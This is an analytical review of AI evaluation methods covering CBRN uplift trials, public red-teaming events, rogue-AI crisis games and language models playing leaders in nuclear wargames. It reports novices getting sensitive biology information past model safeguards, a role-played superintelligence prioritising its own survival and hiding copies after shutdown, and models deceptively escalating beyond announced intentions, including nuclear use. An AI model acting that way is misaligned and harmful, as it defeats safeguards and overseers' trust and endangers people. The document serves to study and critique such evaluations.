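The exercise was too small to rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many cells to detect a difference of 0.22 points. By the usual calculation, the scores are compatible with an average gain of up to roughly 0.8 points, which could be enough to move a plan from untenable to problematic.

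The exercise also cannot show how much a model helps people without relevant skills, who are the main worry for many policymakers. Both crimson cells had a model, and there was no unskilled cell with only the internet for comparison. Their low scores show that a model did not make up for their inexperience, but they might have done even worse without it.

Safeguards are another reason for caution. Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet, which would explain why they scored about the same as cells that had only the internet. The results therefore reflect the models' refusals as well as their knowledge. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for the task. They also assessed only written plans, which may overstate or understate what a team could do in the laboratory.

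Finally, Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, in which case the exercise could have found nothing even if the models were dangerous. This caveat is hard to reconcile with the report's headline conclusion that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" the models' capabilities. The more careful statement near the end, that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", better describes what the exercise established.

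### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers recruited more participants and specified their backgrounds more precisely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon and Nemesys Insights' large study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. The researchers wanted people with a little relevant training. For the biological scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a degree in the field. Each participant received a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used a model.

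The study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, where the model helped non-experts write better attack plans, at least under test conditions before release. In the other areas, experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as a specialist's, but the researchers could not confirm that the model made a material difference. The result for biology is therefore consistent with RAND's.

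Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in two ways. They compared people who planned with the model from the start to people who planned without it. They also had some participants write a plan without the model on one day and improve it with the model the next. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model. People usually improve a plan when they get another day, so some of the gain could be due to the extra time.

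Models made a much bigger difference in a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. People with access to several 2025 models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and only fifteen to thirty minutes a question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

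These results may be low partly because of who took part. Models working alone often did better than people using them, which suggests that people ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Most of the people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that this gave them little incentive to cheat, but they also had little reason to try very hard. On the other hand, some of the biology novices had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so complete beginners might have gained less.

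*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work rather than planning or answering questions. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They did not role-play, because the researchers wanted to measure what they could do, not what they would choose to do.

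In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that having models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before failing.

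How participants used the models partly explains the result. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although much of the work depended on judging things by eye. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The rules also barred participants from studying outside the sessions, a restriction no real attacker would face.

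In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They disagree with some commentators, who concluded that the need for practical skill, which people cannot easily learn from text, protects the world from novices with chatbots. The paper's argument rests on the experience of SecureBio's own scientists, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement.

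A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives better evidence on the same point. It examined one of the harder tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed during the practical work. But participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Many of those who failed did so before their practical skill could make a difference.

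On this count, up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded did so, instead of 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well the average novice would do, since people who choose materials carefully may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they handled poorly written prompts much less well. If newer models can handle such prompts, an attacker needs less skill to benefit from them. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even with equally inexperienced players.

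The newest result is much less informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam, a model about to be released, or an existing model called Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one result was an outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial could not show this because it had no comparison group with only the internet. At most, it failed to show that Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, and in such a small trial one unusual participant could have hidden or created a difference.

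*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the evidence on biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", which is fair. The later trials do not overturn RAND's finding about the models of 2023, because none of them retested those models, but they make it unsafe to assume the finding applies to current ones. Models have since given novices a large advantage on computer-based problems and a confirmed one in planning radiological attacks, while the evidence from real laboratories comes from models now more than a year old. None of these trials gave the strongest models of late 2026 to skilled, determined players with months to work.

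### Opening the exercise to the public

Companies can also look for weaknesses by inviting people they would never think of hiring. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three large public exercises from late 2024, all organised with help from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers tend to come from too narrow a range of backgrounds and to look for harms the company has already named.

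The pilot of ARIA, an AI testing programme at the US standards agency NIST, had the most open recruitment. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did. The organisers also invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers. Players tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. They aimed to produce as many of these violations as possible from three models.

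The exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, was far more selective. The organisers chose its red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot, or about 7% of those enrolled. Over three days, two teams attacked office software and other products that four companies or developers had submitted. Choosing the best scorers makes sense if the aim is to find flaws, but it also means that players are selected by the scoring rule of an earlier exercise. Someone who is good at getting a film guide to reveal an ending may not be the best person to find a leak of confidential documents.

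Singapore's challenge recruited people for their knowledge of a language and culture. The government's media and technology agency and its partners tested models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Noticing an insult or a stereotype may take someone who grew up with it, so an ordinary native speaker is more useful for this work than a security expert from California.

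Kennedy and colleagues say that the Singapore exercise produced useful data for building new tests and identified areas that the government is now working on. They give no count of successful attacks for any of the three events and do not compare the public's findings with those of a professional team attacking the same models. A broad pool of participants plausibly finds things that specialists miss, especially across languages, but they do not measure how many. Several of the paper's authors work for the organisations that ran the exercises, so they are assessing their own method.

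Such events also don't show how often ordinary users would run into trouble. The players were volunteers, many of them probably skilled, and they were trying to make the models fail. A high success rate in the meal-planning task would be good evidence that determined people can get harmful advice, but we could infer very little from it about the risk to someone who only wants a recipe.

### Roles nobody has experience of

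Some roles have no experts to recruit. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing an AI system that becomes more capable than any human. About a dozen people took part, and the other roles included the US President, the President's chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. The game followed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help build better ones and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Each half-hour round covered a few months.

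Steven Adler acknowledges that a superintelligence would probably have better plans than his, so the game may underestimate what such a system could do. But the organisers also decided how fast the AI would improve, and a dice roll determined its goals. Adler's AI was not evil, but it had to put its own survival first if that conflicted with the good of humanity. If an AI with those instructions betrays people, that isn't evidence that real systems are likely to do so. Observers can learn more from the human side of the game, such as which decisions gave the AI an opening and whether anyone noticed.

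Replacing the human with a language model would not solve this, since today's models have no experience of being a superintelligence either.

The other players' beliefs can stand in for missing experience. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a similar exercise with well-known AI thinkers and former government figures. When the AI openly went rogue, the players shut down AI around the world, but by then copies of it were hidden on a few computers. The humans lost because the players largely agreed afterwards that a superintelligence would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, and nobody had to work out how. Sceptical players might have made the same moves and declared that humanity had won, so the result is best read as a record of what these players believed.

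RAND's exercises on AI crises avoid part of this difficulty by asking people to play officials. But by Smith and colleagues' count, only 17 of the 50 participants in the four runs of its *Robot Insurgency* scenario were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied greatly between runs. In one, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none was a principal, while another had only current and former officials.

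This variation is useful when all the groups agree. Players in every run wanted to know who was behind the cyberattack, worried about further attacks and doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. These concerns evidently did not depend on a former deputy secretary taking part. They may have depended on the players' interest in AI, though, and a real crisis would also involve officials who had never thought about it. RAND started with people whose last government post involved AI policy, then added others from agencies with national security duties, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and people recommended by its own experts or earlier invitees.

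RAND asked only for "light roleplay", in which players represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to stick to them. This lets a knowledgeable person speak freely, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a recommendation reflects what a Treasury secretary would say or what the player thinks. If a player agreed to an expensive shutdown that a real Treasury secretary would fight, the exercise would make agreement between departments look easier than it would be.

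The gaps in the players' knowledge are more trustworthy findings than their statements about what they would do. Nobody has experience of negotiating with a rogue AI, and the players said they would need to understand its motives better before trying. But several of the gaps they described already exist today. They did not know which critical infrastructure was most at risk or how to take it offline, and they were unsure how the government would work with the companies that own the machines. If people who have held senior posts cannot answer such questions in a game, there is good reason to check whether anyone in government can.

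The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had a more consistent group of players, with fifteen to twenty senior officials in each session. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had to rely on the developer's own risk assessment. A government can check outside the game whether it would have to do the same.

The officials' choices are harder to interpret because they were playing Cabinet members. Acting against the model's developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and accepting the political and economic damage. The officials discussed these consequences at length, but unlike real ministers, they would not have to defend their decision in public.

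## Language models playing people and states

When organisers cannot recruit ministers or generals, they can use language models to play them. The models are always available and can play the same crisis hundreds of times. Wargamers disagree about whether such games reveal anything about real ministers and generals, or only about the models.

### How a model becomes a player

A language model keeps no memory of earlier turns, so a program has to send it everything it needs before each move. That normally includes a role, a goal, the current situation, a record of past events and the kind of move the model may make. The model replies with a move, and an adjudicator decides the outcome. The program then adds the outcome to the record and starts the next turn. In an example from *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), two models led the invented countries of Azuristan and Crimsonia,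 which were competing for a province. Each stated its plan without seeing the other's, and the adjudicator decided the result. The researchers told the model to avoid war at all costs when it played a "dove" and to put other national interests first when it played a "hawk".

Designers also choose whether players pick moves from a menu or write them in their own words. A program can score menu moves by rule, but someone has to judge what a free-form move would achieve. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 recent works on AI in wargames and found a sharp shift towards free-form play, which they attribute to the rise of language models.

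Researchers can use the results as evidence about people or about the model. Evidence about the model matters because armed forces have begun to use models for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already shape what human strategists discuss. For this purpose, the model doesn't have to resemble anyone, but it must behave in the game as it would when giving real advice, which isn't safe to assume. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, yet all nine models played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

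### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026) describes the best-known recent games in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

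The program gave each leader a biography, a military balance and one of seven crises. President Alpha was cautious and worried about his image, while Premier Beta was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Players saw what their opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. Major betrayals stayed in the record for longer, fading by about 15% a turn to imitate how people remember a shock.

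Each turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear use. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

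| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some of this escalation was accidental. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. This happened at least once in 86% of the games, and it caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. A single step could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, so the 95% may also include strikes that no model chose.

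The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had used a tactical weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not penalize the winner for the people killed. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a player who made a concession would normally have lost territory, so a model playing only to win had little reason to make one.

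Some of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the players read that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The text of another acknowledged the nuclear taboo but said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that launches a strike after reading either text is partly following its briefing.

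The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules and scenarios do not fully explain the results. Claude often escalated to threatening cities but never went further. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning described the alternative to nuclear use as "certain strategic defeat", and it launched a limited strike and won.

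King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), presented this "deadline effect" as one of the findings that matter most for policy. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the imminent attack and the threat of annihilation, and these could have caused some of the change. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

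The three phases did produce a much fuller record than the Arctic game. For example, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went beyond its announcements 70% of the time, which Payne interprets as deliberate deception. The models wrote their assessments before they chose, so these were not excuses invented afterwards, but that doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly noted that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

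### Where the escalation came from

Payne's results were consistent with earlier findings. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play eight countries over fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 preset actions. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when it happened.

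Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, therefore expected their own models to escalate. In the first test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), models played two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute in a military crisis. The models avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found ways to avoid war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In both tests, the players had set their own agendas. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

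League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives set in a game rather than from the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times, which they concede is not enough to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It initially set no goals for the players, who wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

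Either could plausibly matter. Ten of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear weapons, so the model saw them every turn, whereas a player writing freely has to think of them. Rivera and colleagues also used a menu. However, the third test suggests that models can turn to nuclear weapons without a menu if they have a strong enough goal. Payne's scoring could also matter, since it rewarded players for escalating regardless of their instructions.

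League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of a model to test whether escalation depends mainly on the game's design. Some runs would use a menu of moves and others would allow free-form moves. In each group, the designers would set the goal in some runs and leave it to the model in others. If escalation depended mainly on these choices, the results of earlier studies would reflect their games more than the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) similarly adds sentences about threats to national survival and particular nuclear weapons to otherwise comparable scenarios. This can measure the effect of the story, but it doesn't show what happens when a model has no set goal or no menu.

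Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie, who helped develop the experimental wargames of 2018, look for the cause in the models' training data. They argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, resolve and deterrence, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. A model could therefore learn a more warlike picture of nuclear decision-making than officials hold.

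This is a reasonable explanation for why models know how to argue for escalation, but it does not explain when they escalate. GPT-5.2 had the same training with or without a deadline, and League and Dawson's models backed away from war until the instructions changed. Older computer players also count against the theory. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that early American attempts to replace human wargamers with computer models led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use. Those programs had not been trained on books about deterrence, so a game can produce escalation without such training.

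Payne's theory about training is mainly about restraint. Developers train models on human ratings that favour helpful and harmless answers, and Payne suspects that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain. Panda and Reddie describe the theory as explaining why models are escalation-happy, which is nearly the opposite. Payne cannot test the theory without access to OpenAI's training methods.

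### Evidence about people

Panda and Reddie's main objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the cause, is that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. Human players bring professional habits, tacit knowledge and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers, and in the debrief they can examine why they acted as they did. On this view, a game between models produces data about models but little evidence about a nuclear crisis between human leaders.

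League and Dawson reply that teams of people and AI systems will probably make future decisions, so a wargame should study whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the games, but it doesn't answer the objection, since Panda and Reddie already accept that we can learn about models from them. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a wargame.

Payne's more direct answer is that researchers could use models to explore crises that would be too expensive or too dangerous to study otherwise, if they first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. This is hard to check because there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare the models' behavior with. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. That is better than no check,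 but a model may have been trained on accounts of those disputes and be repeating what happened. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. A model that repeats history like this would match past events very well but be useless for studying a new crisis.

Other uses don't require models to behave like people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to test theories of international relations without claiming that they mirror leaders. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that the technology will mainly affect how people think about escalation and bargaining. If a model suggests a move that planners had overlooked, they can judge it on its merits. Panda and Reddie also think models could assist by drafting scenarios,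 suggesting how an adversary might respond and sorting through notes after a game.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace expert players in matrix games, in which players argue for what their moves should achieve. Cohen points out that people arrive with grudges, prefer some colleagues to others and forget things, all of which also affect real decisions. Designers can imitate some of these traits, as Payne did with fading memories. But the model then forgets what the designer's theory says people forget, so the game cannot test whether that theory is right.

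### Comparisons with human players

Two studies have given people and models the same game. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US President on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they recommended a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long superseded, played separately, using the same briefings. In each simulated game, one model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then the team's decisions.

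Across the two moves there were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means only that a statistical test found no clear difference in how often they chose the action. The count also treats every action as equally important, which makes GPT-3.5 look better than it should, because although it came closest to the experts overall, it was more likely than the newer models to open fire on the Chinese boats and to let the weapon work fully automatically.

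How aggressive the models were compared with the experts depended on the discussion they wrote out before deciding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and closer to the human teams when they wrote one, so they had apparently been too cautious without it. With longer discussions, GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts. A researcher could therefore make a model look more or less warlike by changing the length of the discussion between its imaginary advisers. People often cite the study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, and Payne describes it this way, but this oversimplifies the results.

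The models portrayed people poorly. The simulated advisers gave short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and telling the models that the players had to debate did not help. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions. Organisers of human games often want to study the mix of players.

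Payne's games provide similar evidence, although the models were newer and each played a single leader. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all played both the cautious president and the erratic premier, and Payne reports that each model kept its own style in both roles. Payne counts this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. It also makes the games less useful for learning about a particular leader, because the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the role.

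The newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with students in four simulations from American university programmes, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The models received the same reading and options. The table gives the percentage of decisions on which each model chose the same action as the students. The wildfire simulation had only one round.

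| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Solopova and colleagues' conclusion that models approximate human decisions at first and then diverge may be too generous to the models. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students' decisions between 17% and 33% of the time, and in the second round no model did clearly better than that. The four best models did in the first round, but there were only 63 decisions to compare.

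The study also did not measure how often two groups of people would make the same decisions. The 63 decisions covered 22 countries and organisations with up to three choices each, so there was roughly one human answer per question. A 54% match would be an excellent score for a model if a second group of students had agreed with the first only half the time, but a poor one if two groups usually agreed. Even a perfect match would show only that a model plays like a student, and Redd and colleagues found that students can be much less ready to act than military officers.

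All six models' explanations of their choices were mainly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little about outwitting an opponent. GPT-5.2 was also used in Payne's simulations, where it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. A single label such as "hawkish" or "cautious" therefore doesn't describe GPT-5.2 well, and a government that had seen only one of the two studies would be misled about the advice it might get from the model.

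### A chatbot as the opponent

In the Arctic game at George Mason University, NATO officers played against a model. Some said that the speed of its replies put them under constant pressure and made them keep reassessing the risks. The officers also disagreed about how to respond to it. When ChatGPT answered one NATO action with a complaint to the United Nations and staged media footage, some wanted to keep pushing, while others urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument. Wolfe concludes that such an opponent could help an alliance find out where its members' interests diverge. This is probably the most useful result, because real officers disagreed about a problem they might face. The result does not depend on whether Moscow would have made the same move.

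The officers and the outside specialists had more doubts about how well ChatGPT represented Russia. Its moves were consistent from turn to turn, but they did not always seem to work towards a goal. At one point it proposed a United Nations conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian aim. Some participants felt that it would have kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt was supposed to make it respond to NATO's actions, for instance by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's influence if NATO used force, but such small changes had little effect on its behaviour.

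ChatGPT's Russia was also implausibly efficient. Every turn, it produced a coordinated package of military, diplomatic and economic measures, with none of the corruption, supply problems or distorted reporting that hamper the real Russian state. It never tried sending a private message from one head of state to another, which the specialists consider typical of Russia in a crisis. The prompt gave Putin's regime more weight than any other institution but did not describe how Putin makes decisions.

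Wolfe recommends adding a detailed profile of the leader, larger shifts in behaviour after a humiliation or a show of strength, and a clear strategic objective from the start. However, in an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues found that even extreme personalities made no difference to older models, so the institute should check that a profile changes what ChatGPT does as well as how it talks. An explicit objective could have too much effect and make the simulated Russia too reckless instead of too calm, since an objective led League and Dawson's models to use nuclear weapons.

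If the organisers keep changing the prompt until specialists recognise the Russia they know, the model will mostly reflect the specialists' existing opinions. That would be fine for training officers, who need a credible opponent, but it would not be independent evidence of what Russia would do. The institute also did not have a human red team play the same scenario, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have given the officers a harder or more realistic game.

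## How the scenario and instructions shape the result

The organisers of an exercise decide in advance what the players want, what resources they have, what they may not do and how much time they get. These choices make some findings likely and rule others out. A reader who knows only the result can't tell how much of it came from these choices.

### What the scenario lets players do

An assigned goal can affect the result more than anything a player brings to the game. League and Dawson's models started using nuclear weapons when one side's objective changed. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* treats this kind of sensitivity as a test of realism, since a simulated leader who must avoid war at all costs ought to behave differently from one who puts other interests first. That is sensible, but it also means the instruction partly determines the outcome. If designers tell a model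 to seek peace and it does, they have learned that it follows instructions.

The effects of limits on resources and permitted actions are harder to see. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and a half-hour session will miss a flaw that takes days to find. Organisers also often forbid human testers to do certain things. One exercise barred destructive actions but asked testers to record whether such actions would have been feasible, so any finding about them is the tester's opinion. Attacking programs, however, are often told to ignore all legal and ethical limits. If a program finds more than a human team, the different rules may be part of the reason.

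Some restrictions are legitimate. Weuve and colleagues accept that a game about military options may leave out diplomacy, even if diplomacy would normally come first. Researchers can use such a game to compare the military options, but not as evidence that officials would choose force.

Time pressure affects the organisers too. Most professional games must end on a fixed date. According to Rubel's essay in the same catalogue, when a game falls behind, the director skips ahead and the umpires have to assume what the players would have decided in the meantime. The next round then starts from a situation the players did not create. Rubel thought that report writers rarely, if ever, admitted this.

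Players also know that the organisers expect them to act. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) draws on nine American wargames in which Sullivan led the enemy side. In another recent game, the Blue planners wanted to strike a nuclear-armed opponent quickly and were unsettled when the political appointee playing the national leadership took time to think. The appointee told them afterwards that no president would ever have faced a more consequential decision. If the organisers had written the approval into the scenario to save time, as they easily could have, the game would have shown a fast strike and nobody would have learned that the plan depended on the president deciding quickly.

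Scenario writers can take for granted the decision that most needs testing. In Ivy League '82, a simulated Soviet nuclear attack on the United States, the plans for keeping the government running required the president to leave on an airborne command post. Sullivan recounts that Ronald Reagan, playing himself, refused to board it.

Players may also learn more from a game's design than its designers intended. One naval officer kept his ships' radars off in a computer game until the program switched from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on the way, so he turned the radars on and shot the missiles down. His success depended on the program's clock and had little to do with naval defence. A language model may similarly detect signs that a scenario is contrived.

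### Fighting the scenario

Wargamers say that players are "fighting the scenario" when they dispute the situation or its outcomes instead of responding to them. The cell in RAND's biological-attack exercise that spent the first page of its plan arguing with the premise was doing this. Organisers have good reason to discourage it, because a game can't proceed if players reject its starting point, and people tend to find a scenario least plausible when they are losing. According to Sullivan, Blue players often say Red's moves "would never happen" or accuse Red of cheating.

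But players who object to the scenario are sometimes right. Rubel describes a game between students of several American war colleges, in which a RAND computer simulation decided the outcomes. The Blue air commanders kept complaining about their results. After much digging, the staff discovered that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before aircraft had infrared imaging and pilots had night-vision goggles, and no later update had corrected it. Rubel worried about the decisions people might have based on the simulation in the meantime. If the staff had told the commanders to stop fighting the scenario, the error would have gone unnoticed in that game too.

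A whole scenario can go out of date in the same way. *A Tale of Two Wargames* (Compton, 2022) describes two attempts to answer a question from a US secretary of defense. A well-known wargame provider gathered experts for a single large event, using the current planning scenarios. The event led to the conclusion that the United States needed a much larger force. Meanwhile, a small team found that the maps behind those scenarios were decades old and that the landscape had since changed considerably. After playing a custom game about a dozen times, the team was convinced that the existing defence plans could not work. It abandoned them and eventually developed a plan that needed only existing forces.

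The experts at the large event could have played well without discovering this, because the error was in what they had been given. The story is weak evidence, though. Compton, an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, says it happened almost exactly as told, but he fictionalised it to protect those involved, so nobody can check it. He also plainly favours the small team's approach.

Organisers probably do best to write down a player's objection, ask the player to continue, and investigate afterwards. That keeps the game moving without losing the information. The same applies when the player is a language model. Researchers who drop runs in which the model questions the premise or refuses to go on are removing players for fighting the scenario, and their report should say how many runs they dropped.

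### Pressure from sponsors

The people who pay for a game usually influence its scenario, and some of them already know what they want it to show. Rubel's essay describes how a sponsor can control the output without falsifying anything. The sponsor's staff do the planning and evaluation beforehand, under controlled conditions, and the "game" then consists of hand-picked participants discussing the results.

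Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American exercise, is the standard example. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* points out that US Joint Forces Command ran it to test three of its own concepts. The red team, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, exposed flaws in the new approach. By Sullivan's account, the command's leaders decided that this could never happen, restarted the game and heavily constrained the red team.

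When hundreds of people have gathered for a fixed period and one side loses early, the organisers may reasonably restart so that they can use the remaining time for their other questions. The constraints on Red are harder to defend, because once Red could no longer do what had worked, a Blue success could not show that the concept would survive an opponent free to choose its own tactics. *Six Rules for Wargaming* says the command's credibility never recovered, although one of its two authors had served on the red team and was hardly neutral.

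Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, describes pressure from the game director's superiors and senior players as well as from sponsors. In one game he watched, a retired three-star officer who was leading a cell redesigned the game while it was under way. The changes seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer, because the game director lacked the skill and courage to object.

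Downes-Martin advises directors to interview the sponsor in person before designing anything, and to ask what the sponsor wants and why, why the sponsor doesn't already have it, and when the sponsor will leave the post. After one sponsor's staff briefed him on the top priority, he insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them.

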